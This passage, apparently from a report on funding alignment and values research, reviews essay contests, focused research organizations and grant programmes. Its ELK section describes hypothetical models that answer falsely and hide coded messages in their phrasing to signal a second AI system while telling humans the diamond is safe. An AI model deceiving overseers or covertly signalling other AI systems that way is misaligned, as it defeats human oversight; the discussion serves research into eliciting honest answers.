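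Several people said they had stopped entering, or never started, because the winners convinced them that they couldn't compete with full-time researchers. First prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, researchers at the Australian National University. A reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second *Announcement* (2018) complained that the paper was already in progress and that the prize should pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen.

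A reply that appears to come from Christiano rejected the idea of withholding money from people who would have done the work anyway. According to the reply, this would save a little money but make every entrant pretend that the prize had made the difference, and the long-term aim was for good alignment work to reliably earn money. That is a reasonable defence of an annual prize with a large endowment, but a weaker one for a prize that closed after four rounds, because nobody could plan a career around it.

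The complaint is also only partly true. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure fails once people start optimizing for it. In the discussion of Mowshowitz and colleagues' results, Garrabrant said that the post had sat 20% finished for months and would probably have stayed that way. Finishing it led to further public writing. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported that Vanessa Kosoy won the $7,500 first prize in the third round for a research agenda. Kosoy later said that without the prize the essay would probably have come much later or never.

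### Testing proposals by trying to break them

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) had an equally open aim, but the center made part of the judging checkable. The center's paper *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes its research method as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train a model to answer honestly. A "breaker" then tries to describe a possible situation in which a model trained that way would still give false answers despite containing the information needed to answer correctly.

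Before the contest, the breaker had beaten every proposal the center could think of. The published contest rules listed nine features of the situations it had used. One was that working out what a person would believe may take far less computing than translating what the model knows. Another was that camera tampering may be impossible to detect afterward. An entrant won at least $5,000 if the breaker had to add a feature to the list to beat their proposal.

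The most popular idea was to have a second AI system do some task using only the first model's answers, and to reward the first model when the second does well. A model that only repeats what a person would believe leaves out what it knows about the stolen diamond, so its answers should be less useful. The breaker's first response is that the model could hide a code in its phrasing, so that its answers state that the diamond is safe while their wording signals to the second system that it is gone.

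The Alignment Research Center thought that such codes would nearly always be available, so proposals that this response defeated earned only a $1,000 honourable mention. Better versions allowed only short answers and required them to be consistent with each other. To defeat those, the breaker had to assume that the model could hide its message in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The center considered that a substantial extra assumption and paid full prizes for these versions.

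Once the center published a new counterexample, later proposals had to survive it as well, so a proposal that would have won in January could fail in February. In the first batch, 8 of 25 entrants won a total of $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center. The whole contest awarded 32 prizes for 197 proposals, so later entrants seem to have done worse. The center acknowledged that its standards shifted halfway through, which may also explain part of this.

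The contest paid out $274,000, including awards for 24 honourable mentions. The rules offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea that the center hadn't considered or could refute only with a new idea, but no prize exceeded $20,000. Most entrants proposed ideas the center had already considered. The center lists 16 people or teams, about half of everyone it names, under the idea of helping a second AI system, so in Wright's terms the contest paid for the same attempt many times.

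The Alignment Research Center wanted new ideas from the contest, but it also said in the rules that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who sat on the center's board and so couldn't take the money, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000. He didn't expect them to lead to real progress, but felt that he now understood the report well enough to find fault with it. The center's later work on ELK relied on a different problem, how to reason by assuming that things are independent until shown otherwise. That problem isn't among the proposals the center described in the contest results.

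A similar game could work for the question of whose wishes an AI assistant should follow. One person proposes a rule, and another looks for a case in which it gives a plainly wrong answer. Philosophers already argue this way. But while everyone in the ELK contest agreed that a false answer was a failure, the defender of an ethical rule can accept the strange answer and say that our intuitions are wrong. The game would therefore need a list of cases whose answers entrants agree to accept, and it would work only for the cases on that list.

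### Paying critics to change a funder's mind

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, held a contest for essays that might change its own views about when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000.

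Shay Ben Moshe, a reader commenting on Schukraft's announcement, recalled that under the rules an essay could succeed by shifting a judge's best estimate, changing how uncertain the judge was, clarifying a concept, or identifying the crux of a disagreement. This criterion is clever because judges can observe in themselves whether an essay met it. Open Philanthropy could have asked each judge for a probability of catastrophe before and after reading an essay, and published the difference.

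It didn't do this with the results, and readers asked what had changed. Schukraft answered that the winning essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much as a group. Another commenter worried that most of the work would be wasted because outsiders didn't know which arguments the judges had accepted and which they had only thought were well expressed.

Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Few funders say this when announcing who has won $50,000, but it is unsurprising given the studies in which separate committees disagreed about grants and papers.

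All six winning essays appear to argue that AI is further off or less dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed. Schukraft said this was natural in a contest for the best challenges to the funder's view. Some readers took it as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried, and one was upset. An essay arguing that the risk was much higher would also have challenged the funder's view, so the winners may reflect which kind of challenge the judges had in mind.

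The strongest challenge came from outside the contest. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000, more than it paid for any contest essay, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants forecast existential risks and tried to persuade each other. The institute had run the tournament in 2022, before the contest opened, and Open Philanthropy had neither requested nor funded it at the time.

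### Judges who explained themselves

The best record of how judges think comes from a smaller, more philosophical contest in 2024, when the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 for essays on how AI might automate wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, roughly defined philosophy as looking for answers by thinking when you can't observe them. The judges considered the importance of the topic, the quality of the analysis or ideas, the clarity and care of the writing, and their own excitement to see the work taken further.

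The essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy drew 90 entries. After one judge withdrew, three of the remaining four commented on individual winners: the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley, and Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on how AI systems make decisions. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes both their praise and their criticism.

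| Winner and prize | Saad | Nguyen | Manley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Laine, $7,000 | Nominated it for a top prize and found its main distinction persuasive | Trusted the author's care, but missed a big original idea | Doubted the main claim and told readers to read an opposing essay too |
| Thane Ruthenis, $6,000 | Found it thought-provoking but too bold | Liked its ambition, but found many claims stated without argument | Liked much of it, but thought it defined only one part of philosophy |
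| Chris Leong, $4,000 | Nominated it for a top prize and praised its comparison of approaches | Valued the overview, but didn't accept the conclusion | No published comment |
| Gabriel Recchia, $3,000 | Wanted more practical work of this kind | Thought the direction promising but not new | No published comment |

The judges mostly noticed the same features but differed over how much they should count. Saad and Nguyen both saw that Ruthenis made bold claims with too little support and that Recchia's proposal was simple. Saad preferred sensible, practical suggestions to grand theory, at least for now. Nguyen liked practical proposals too, but marked Recchia down for adding little to the ideas. Manley mainly cared whether the central concept made sense.

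Another entry won one of the $500 runner-up prizes despite stronger objections. It argued that language models need a certain kind of reasoning to do philosophy well. Nguyen enjoyed it, but guessed that giving models this ability would do more harm than good. Manley thought that it used its key term in two incompatible senses.

Disagreements like these are about what makes an essay valuable, so a larger panel wouldn't settle them. The funder could settle them by announcing beforehand how much originality should count relative to usefulness. That would make the winner more predictable and let entrants know which kind of essay to write.

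AI Impacts found that the judges agreed more about which four essays were best than about their order, so it dropped its planned first prize of $10,000 and second prize of $5,000. Instead, it split $20,000 among the four based on the judges' average views. This was sensible because a large gap between first and second prize mostly rewards luck when judges can identify the best entries but can't rank them.

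### An essay prize with one main judge

Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, tried a much cheaper contest in April 2026. *Manifund Essay Prize* (Chen, 2026) offered $500 for the best essay on each of three questions: how to manage a coming surge of AI money for charity, how to build an AI safety community in San Francisco, and how to turn forecasts into better decisions. It also offered small extras, such as a conference ticket, and set a deadline four days later. Chen judged the entries, with help from Saul Munn on the forecasting ones.

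In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026), Chen explained why he had chosen 12 essays to honour. He often cited agreement as a reason. One essay expressed his own reasons for creating the San Francisco category, and he said he had little to add to that category's winner, which urged animal advocates to move to the city. He also honoured an essay he disagreed with, which called forecasting overrated. It had caused the most discussion, and he would have considered it for a higher prize if it hadn't arrived long after the deadline.

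In the August comment on OscarD's post that played down large sums, Chen said he had become less optimistic about essay prizes in particular, including some of Open Philanthropy's well-paid ones. He still wanted funders to experiment with prizes, especially ambitious ones such as advance market commitments, and he thought contests were very good at finding talented people.

### How much work the money bought

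| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Money per entry | Awards per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | about 99 | $60,000 | about $600 | 17 |
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | about $1,400 | 28 |
| AI Worldviews | 135 | $225,000 | about $1,700 | 4 |
| AI Impacts | 90 | $25,000 | about $280 | 16 |

Under the judging-noise model, the prize money seems to have had very little to do with how hard people worked. Suppose AI Impacts had put its whole $25,000 into one prize for 90 equally able entrants, and its judges could pick the better of two essays 60% of the time. The prize would justify only about $56 of extra effort from each entrant. The same calculation for the Worldviews contest gives about $330. Since $56 is too little to explain the work of writing a careful philosophical essay, the serious entrants must have had other reasons.

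One participant in the AI Alignment Prize was confident that the money wasn't the motive, and guessed that the prize had worked by showing amateurs that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. The prize also led Garrabrant to finish a post abandoned as a draft. A deadline and a promise to read the submissions might have achieved much of this for less money.

One of the essays that placed second in Chen's contest came out before he announced the prize, so the contest can't have prompted it. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, essays published from September 2022 were eligible, although the contest didn't launch until March 2023. Open Philanthropy had announced in 2022 that a contest was coming, so some of the early essays may still have been written in response.

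None of these contests had a comparison group, so the only evidence of their effects comes from entrants' own accounts, and grateful winners are not impartial. A funder could learn more by copying the Royal Agricultural Society's rotation. It could publish a list of six questions, offer prizes on two of them each year, and see whether people write more about a question in the years it has a prize. This would cost almost nothing beyond the prizes.

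### The cost of reading

Judging probably cost more than one would guess from the prize tables. Suppose AI Impacts spent half an hour per essay on shortlisting, and each of four judges then spent three hours on each of 20 essays, including discussion and written comments. The total would be 285 hours, worth $28,500 at $100 an hour, which is more than all the prizes together.

Scarce expertise makes this worse. The few people who could judge ELK proposals would otherwise have been working on the problem themselves. The counterexample test helped because judges could stop reading once they recognized a known flaw, but a philosophical essay with no obvious flaw takes the longest to judge.

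The simplest way to reduce the reading load for judges is to keep entries short. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for answers of up to 1,000 words to one of four questions about AI. Patel's *Blog prize winners* reports more than 600 entries, which one person could read at an ordinary speed in about 40 hours. The limit suits a question such as what a poor country should do about AI, where a good answer may depend on one insight. It is less suitable for a moral argument that has to address its strongest objections.

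### Rewarding agreement

OscarD warns that expert panels encourage entrants to guess what the judges want and write something that looks good to them. In the earlier example, where 60% of qualified judges hold one view, a panel of nine picks the entry arguing for that view 73% of the time. An entrant who correctly guesses the more popular view and argues for it is then nearly three times as likely to win as a rival on the other side.

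The records show less crude favouritism than this would suggest. The Dijon judges rewarded an attack on the arts and sciences. The AI Alignment Prize paid $2,000 for a post whose main proposal the organizers didn't like, because they found its philosophy interesting. AI Impacts gave $500 to an essay by Oscar Delaney (OscarD) that argued against making AI systems "wise", and Open Philanthropy spent its whole budget on people who disagreed with it. Copenhagen is the clearest case of favouritism, though the judges there had other complaints too.

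Still, these examples may make judges look more open-minded than they are. A judge can enjoy a clever opponent who shares the judge's vocabulary and cites the same authors, yet find someone who rejects the framing of the question merely confused. Saad noticed something similar when reading Ruthenis's essay. Many of its ideas were familiar to Saad from the writings of the Rationalist community, a mostly online movement interested in reasoning and AI, and a philosopher who hadn't read those would have overestimated the essay's originality. Nguyen noticed that nearly all its examples came from the same community. Different judges could have found the essay more brilliant or more parochial.

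Judges' bias may affect which essays get written more than which ones win. A philosopher who expects the panel to dismiss an argument won't spend a month on it. AI Impacts judged its main prizes blind as far as it could. This protects unknown writers, but it doesn't protect unpopular views, because the judges can still see an essay's conclusion.

Open Philanthropy's approach of asking for disagreement is better, and other funders could copy it. It works best when the funder has a definite position for critics to dispute, as Open Philanthropy did on the probability of catastrophe. A funder asking whom an AI assistant should serve would first have to publish its own answer. It would also need to invite objections from several directions, or it would get six essays that all argue in the same one.

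### Finding people and publishing criticism

Defenders of essay prizes can argue that a contest that never identifies the best answer may still find people worth hiring and put useful criticism in public. Rousseau was an obscure musician before he won the Dijon Academy's essay prize. Chen recalls that another essay competition he helped to run led the newsletter ChinaTalk to hire the winner as an editor. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel said openly that the point of his contest was to hire a research collaborator, because he couldn't tell from a thousand CVs who could think well about an unfamiliar subject.

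The best argument for such contests is probably that they help employers find promising researchers. Noise in the judging also matters less for this purpose, because an employer looking for five researchers doesn't need to know which of them wrote the best essay. The employer only needs a good group, and the AI Impacts judges could agree on that. The employer can then talk to the people in it, or give them a small paid project, before committing more money.

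The evidence that contests find new people is mixed. Alexander Turner was a student working on molecule design when he won money in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for an idea he had developed in his spare time. He shared first prize in the fourth round and went on to a career in AI safety. But several other prizes went to people who had already won one. Garrabrant and Kosoy each won in both of the first two rounds, Ruthenis won money in the ELK contest before AI Impacts, and Leong's essay for Chen came second in its category two years after the AI Impacts prize. Patel's top two places went to an assistant professor and a start-up founder, who had little need of a contest to be noticed.

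Separate panels picked some of the same winners, so their choices can't have been purely random. But the panels came from overlapping circles and may share a taste for a certain kind of writing. A funder hoping to bring moral philosophers into AI research would have to advertise far outside those circles and choose judges whose approval would help a philosopher's career.

Small rewards for many people also seem better for this purpose than a few big ones. After the AI Alignment Prize closed, the organizer who had doubted the value of more money concluded that beginners need gradual encouragement and mentoring. The ELK contest came closer to providing both. It paid more than a quarter of entries, and the center offered to comment on rough outlines before people wrote full proposals.

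Published criticism can help readers even when the verdict is doubtful. AI Impacts sent the judges' comments to the winners before announcing the results, and several revised their essays. Leong split one essay in two and put less weight on the proposal that hadn't convinced Nguyen. Readers got the improved essays along with the judges' remaining objections, so they didn't have to take the ranking on trust. The Worldviews contest spent nine times as much on prizes but published much less about what the judges had found convincing. The Berlin academy had at least let readers compare for themselves by printing Kant's essay in the same volume as Mendelssohn's in 1764.

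## Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) gives researchers a salary, colleagues and equipment from the start, whereas an essay contest can find a promising researcher but provides none of these. In return, the FRO's founders have to say what they will build. That requirement suits some of the tools needed for research on values much better than the research itself.

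### Projects that fall between universities and companies

The idea comes from a policy memo written for the winner of the 2020 US election. *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) argues that universities reward individual credit, which discourages the teamwork that large engineering projects need. Companies and start-ups are good at teamwork but have little reason to build public goods. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes the missing work as tools, datasets and processes that are "neither profitable nor publishable".

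Rodriques and Marblestone proposed independent teams, each with a chief executive and full-time core staff from both universities and industry. Each team would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and pursue a numerical target or a concrete design goal. It would share interesting discoveries outside its mission but leave the follow-up to others. It would have a planned end, after which a company, a larger public project or a permanent host could take over what it had built.

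In 2022 Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues made the case again in *Nature*. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* describes organizations, each with a budget of $20–100 million for about five years and milestones such as improving a measuring system's resolution tenfold.

Paying for five years up front lets a team try things that may not work at first. The lemonade-stand experiment, where the threat of an early stop discouraged exploration, gives this some support. But the planned end removes one incentive to deliver. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, researchers deliver because they want the next grant, and under the 2020 memo an FRO would be renewed only in exceptional cases. The founders still have their reputations to protect, but the funder has to rely more on milestones and on a board that watches the work.

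### The Lean FRO

Lean, the language used for the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, existed for ten years before it had an FRO. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and volunteers later used it to build Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Lean still needed faster checking, better documentation and a standard library, but such work, though useful, rarely helps an academic career. Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches and supports FROs, identified Lean as important while looking for missing tools in mathematics.

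De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 with a five-year mission. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists its targets, which include handling proofs a million lines long. The Riemann proof had 17 million lines. The first year's goals fell into eight categories, including automating more of proof writing and launching a website for sharing Lean packages. Lean FRO wrote in its own review of the year that it was pleased with its progress. A later presentation by de Moura lists 19 staff.

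According to the timeline in Lean FRO's *About*, the team released a new compiler in August 2025, along with a command called "grind", which tries to fill in steps of a proof automatically. People installed Lean's main editing tool more than 30,000 times in 2024, and the total passed 100,000 in September 2025. By May 2025, more than 50 university courses had used Lean.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the FRO caused. Development of the current version of Lean began in 2018, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to it in the same month the FRO started. AI companies then took up Lean because it lets a computer check a model's proofs, and they would probably have wanted such a language even without the FRO. The FRO's work may have kept them from choosing a rival or building their own.

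The Lean FRO also departs from the original design by continuing to raise money instead of living on one large initial sum. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* announced $5 million each for the FRO and Mathlib in 2025. If each of 19 employees costs $250,000 a year, the FRO's share would last about a year. In 2026 Harmonic, a start-up that builds on Lean, gave the FRO money, and Amazon, where de Moura also works, made the largest donation the FRO has ever received.

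The Lean FRO has something close to customers. Amazon can't stop competitors from using Lean, but it gains enough from better software to pay for some of Lean's development. Probably no donor would gain enough to fund work on a rule that protects strangers from an AI assistant's users.

The FRO's plans have become shorter as AI has improved. Lean FRO (2026) covers only the six months from September, because the field is changing too quickly for a yearly plan. The team also declined to build a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. A team that had promised a debugger in a three-year contract might have had to build it anyway.

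Lean FRO's plans for after its five-year mission are less clear. An early roadmap proposed moving to a permanent foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. The mission has less than two years left, and the current roadmap doesn't include that move among its deliverables.

### The record so far

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021, and it had launched ten FROs by December 2025. It reports raising almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. Most of the public information about the results comes from Convergent and its supporters. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and conducted by its head, Marblestone lists the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, new methods for mapping brain circuits, and brain implants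 that reached human studies unusually fast. FAS also published the 2020 memo, and both of its authors had been FAS fellows, so the interviewer was unlikely to be sceptical.

Marblestone says that FROs have improved the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, by a factor of 27. Marblestone and Gamick (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe what seems to be the same advance as a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples a laboratory can analyse in parallel. These two measures can differ widely. If a third of the cost of each sample goes on preparation that doesn't get cheaper, analysing 30 samples at once cuts the cost per sample by a factor of less than three.

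Neither the interview nor the field notes name an FRO that closed early or missed a milestone, though ten risky projects are unlikely to have all gone to plan. Most may be too young to have failed, or a failing project may change its plan before outsiders notice. Marblestone says that a small number have become new non-profits, which was one of the intended outcomes.

Marblestone and Gamick are more open about their mistakes in setting milestones. Many early proposals copied the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which writes specific intermediate and final goals into its contracts. Convergent found that teams often couldn't predict the right milestones years ahead. The usual start-up measures, such as revenue and number of users, didn't fit either.

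It now advises each team to keep one fixed long-term aim and revise its near-term goals several times a year. Teams also set "go/no-go" points, where a bad enough result would justify abandoning the project. At a lower level, they set ordinary quarterly tasks, such as hiring a laboratory manager or rerunning a set of samples.

This is probably a better way to run research, but it gives the funder less to enforce, because a team that can rewrite its targets will rarely miss one. Convergent tries to address this by sitting on each FRO's board, acting as an intermediary with funders, and holding the team to the milestones Convergent considers most important. The funder therefore relies heavily on Convergent's judgement, even though FROs have much more concrete goals than most research. The people making those judgements are also about to change, since Convergent Research's *A mission control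 for frontier technology* announced that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on 1 December 2026 and become an adviser.

Rodriques calls the FRO model "still an experiment". Independent evidence may come from a University of Glasgow study of the first group of FROs to go through Convergent's UK programme, described in *Focused Research Organisations* (2025). The researchers are using interviews and documents, and are working with Convergent itself. They may learn a lot about how such organizations form, but without a comparison group, such as the teams that narrowly missed selection, they won't be able to tell whether ordinary grants would have achieved more with the same money.

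### Governments try the model

The UK programme receives money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won places on a six-month residency to develop their plans. One of their ideas was hardware for governing AI, similar to the chip-verification devices that OscarD considered the best target for a prize. In December 2025, Marblestone expected the residency to produce one or two new FROs in 2026.

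The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a much larger program in May 2026. It plans to spend $1.5 billion over a decade on "X-Labs", independent teams that build new technology outside universities and companies. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September NSF added AI for physical systems, the link between protein sequences and their functions, and energy-efficient computing.

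A team first gets up to $1.5 million for a preparation phase of about nine months. If NSF selects it to continue, it can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible renewal. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reported a minimum of $10 million a year when NSF previewed the scheme. At those rates, $1.5 billion spread evenly over time would support between 3 and 15 full-sized labs at once.

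X-Labs get their money differently from the FROs in the 2020 memo. Under NSF's published rules, a team proposes milestones and a payment for each, and NSF pays only after it accepts that the team has met the milestone. This moves the scheme from push funding towards pull funding. It also brings back some of the hold-up problem, because NSF could refuse to accept finished work. Quarterly payments limit how much a team can lose this way, and the team can ask to renegotiate its milestones.

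The go/no-go decision is a larger risk. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in July that NSF hadn't yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would continue. The preparation phase was expected to start in December. At the beginning of that month, NSF's programme page still named no winners, so there is no evidence yet about X-Labs' results.

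### What an FRO could build for questions about values

Marblestone's advice to founders comes close to ruling out normative research. He tells them to say what they will build and why it would be far better than anything that exists, rather than propose to "investigate a question". Normative research investigates questions, such as whose wishes an assistant should follow when its user's instructions harm outsiders. A team could promise a draft theory in the second year and a final one in the fourth, but meeting those milestones would only show that it had written something. The team would also struggle to set a go/no-go point, since few results would convince everyone that a moral theory had failed.

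An FRO would also make it awkward for researchers to change their minds. Marblestone wants everyone on the founding team to be "all in" on the same aim, which makes sense for building a cheaper microscope. But suppose a team sets out to develop a rule based on what outsiders would consent to, and after two years its best philosopher decides that consent is the wrong basis. That might be the most valuable finding the project could have produced, yet the chief executive would have good reason to treat it as a problem.

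Tools for public deliberation are a much better fit, and Marblestone and Gamick list them among the areas Convergent is looking into. An FRO could aim for software that lets 1,000 people discuss a difficult case within a week, for less than $50 per person. It could also aim for two separately recruited groups to reach the same conclusion at least 80% of the time. A funder could check both targets, and the second would directly measure how much a verdict depends on who took part. The software would remain useful for other questions after the team disbanded.

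Reaching the second target wouldn't show that the groups were right. Two groups from the same country may agree because they share a prejudice. Somebody also has to decide whom to invite, and if the assistant's users outnumber the people they might harm, both groups could reliably favour the users.

A focused research organization could also build a dataset of moral judgements. It could ask people in many countries what an assistant should do about an unfair complaint to a landlord or a doubtful refund claim, and record their reasons as well as their answers. Salaried staff would have no reason to fill the dataset with easy cases, unlike writers paid $500 for each case on which judges agree.

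Marblestone warns that a project probably isn't right for an FRO if an existing institution could do it if given more money. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere collected about 40 million judgements on dilemmas for driverless cars without founding an FRO. A new organization might be worthwhile for something harder, such as following the same people for several years to see which judgements they still hold after discussion and experience.

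An FRO could also build a test suite to measure how reliably a model follows a given rule about harm to outsiders. The work needs engineers as well as ethicists, and companies may be reluctant to publish tests that make their own products look bad. But the tests, like the ARC Prize's puzzles, would need regular replacement, so an FRO that closes after five years would have to find a permanent host with the money to keep writing new ones.

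Building any of these tools requires moral choices. If a dataset lets people answer only "help" or "refuse", it can't record the view that the assistant should help but warn the user about the neighbour. Developers who train on the dataset may then never consider that option. An FRO should publish such choices and invite criticism before it collects the data, because they will be expensive to change later.

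A funder could instead use the $30 million that one FRO might cost to employ 30 philosophers for five years at $200,000 a year each. If the main obstacle is a lack of good arguments, hiring philosophers is probably a better use of the money than building software. If philosophers already have plausible rules but nobody knows how they work in thousands of real conversations, the FRO looks better.

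NSF would be unlikely to fund either deliberation software or a theory of whom AI should serve. Under its X-Labs rules, it excludes technologies whose only remaining challenges are non-technical, and it expects teams to produce more than papers and datasets. The software might qualify if it involved a hard technical problem, but the theory would not.

### Open-ended institutes

A funder who wants a team to investigate a question can pay for an institute that doesn't promise a product. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, included this option in the 2025 proposal that first used the name "X-Labs". According to Zhang, the proposal called for 25 independent organizations, each receiving $10–50 million a year for seven years. rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* describes flexible long-term grants for risky basic science.

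The proposal describes several kinds of lab. An "X02" lab would build a defined tool or dataset, so Rodriques compares it to an FRO. An "X01" lab would bring talented people together around a broad problem and leave room for unexpected discoveries. An "X03" lab would find and support other labs, as Convergent does. Watney told Zhang that he would love to see such models used for more basic research, but NSF's version is closer to an FRO.

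In a 2022 memo for FAS, Reinhardt argued that the people who design research should also control its money, because they learn things during the work that nobody could have put in a proposal. This seems especially true of philosophy, where finding out that the original question was confused can count as progress. Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also favours long, flexible funding, at least for scientists with strong records. Reinhardt acknowledged in the memo that many of the new organizations were too young to have clear results.

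This freedom makes it hard for the funder to tell slow progress from no progress. An FRO that hasn't built its microscope after five years has plainly failed. But an institute on AI and values could publish respectable papers for decades without helping anyone decide how an assistant should behave, and its staff would always have reasons to continue. A fixed term of seven to ten years, with a review by outsiders who don't share the institute's approach, would reduce this risk.

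Resolution, which launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is an open-ended institute for AI alignment that is now forming. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. They want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. If their early work goes well, they hope to raise at least ten times that, because they expect to spend heavily on AI models that do research.

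Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once. Any of them could fail, but the founders hope that one success would give people better reasons to trust an advanced AI system before training it. If it pursued five approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. The real odds are probably lower, because the approaches all depend partly on AI being able to automate research. The founders also think putting the researchers in one organization will help them combine partial results. If separate groups shared ideas only every six months, they might get just a few chances before superintelligence arrived.

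A portfolio works less well for normative questions. In alignment theory, a proof or an experiment can give some indication of which approach is working. But an institute that funded five theories of whom AI should serve might end up with five well-argued answers and no way to tell which had succeeded. The research could still be useful if the theories agreed about many practical cases, because developers could act on that agreement while the argument continued.

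Resolution's initial list of research areas includes methods for supervising AI, theories of how models learn, and game theory, but not the question of what values an AI system should have. One reader of the announcement recommended adding research on what advanced AI should be aligned to, since the answer affects the rest of the work. The founders say their list isn't final and depends on which research directors join.

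Its structure may be more useful to a funder of normative work than its research plan. Each research director will have considerable freedom over hiring, culture and research direction. The founders chose this partly because they think safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and worry that their own could too. An institute on values could appoint directors who disagree about ethics, let each hire their own staff, and pay them to criticize each other's work.

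That would preserve some disagreement, but the directors would still report to one person, who could decide whose group grew. A large institute could also weaken criticism from outside. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers by recruiting the same people as other organizations, and it doesn't plan to train many beginners. Few philosophers work seriously on AI, so an institute that hired 30 of them might leave hardly anyone independent enough to review its work.

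## Grant programmes for alignment and values research

Grant programmes let a funder support scarce researchers where they already work instead of gathering them into one institute. They fund AI alignment research on a large scale, and a few also accept research on values. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, ran a funding call in 2026 on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have moral status. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds joint projects by humanities scholars and AI researchers. In 2023, OpenAI ran a programme that funded ways to give the public a say in how AI behaves.

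| Programme | Awards | How much is normative | What counts as delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 60 grants, usually £50,000 to £1 million | Almost none | Milestone reports and a final report |
| Longview, digital minds | Applied grants of about $50,000 to $2 million; research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year | A minority of the topics | For fellows, no fixed product |
| Schmidt Sciences, humanities and AI | 15 to 25 grants of $100,000 to $800,000 | Little | Research results for both fields |
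| OpenAI, democratic inputs | 10 grants of $100,000 | Nearly all, but about methods | A prototype tried on at least 500 people, a public report and open code |

### What the programmes pay for

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. About 1 applicant in 13 won a grant, and the £27 million fund averages £450,000 per project.

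OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's contribution doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund support more of the projects that already passed review. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour research that suits it without interfering with the expert panel.

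The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the programme to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Neither question covers whose wishes an assistant should follow when its user's instructions harm outsiders. One funded project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies rules and institutions for AI systems that people already use. It may produce useful ideas about balancing interests, but its stated aim is to balance capability with safety.

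The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team submits its milestone report. At the end of the project, it checks whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. A team therefore risks about a month's costs at a time, which limits the hold-up problem. The criteria also include a defined method, expected outcomes and "clear, tangible outputs". A philosopher could promise a paper comparing three theories of whom AI should serve, but a panel looking for outputs that developers can use might rank it below most other proposals.

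The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for summer 2026. It later said that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to run other academic grants. This weakens one reason for grantees to do good work, the hope of getting another grant.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* comes closer to questions of value, since it includes research on how society should respond to AI systems that may have interests of their own. Among philosophical proposals, Longview favours work on such questions, or on what makes an experience good or bad, over purely theoretical philosophy of mind. The programme's announcement, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026), describes more interest in how society should respond than a year earlier. Most of the listed topics are still about measuring AI welfare,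 training people or communicating with the public.

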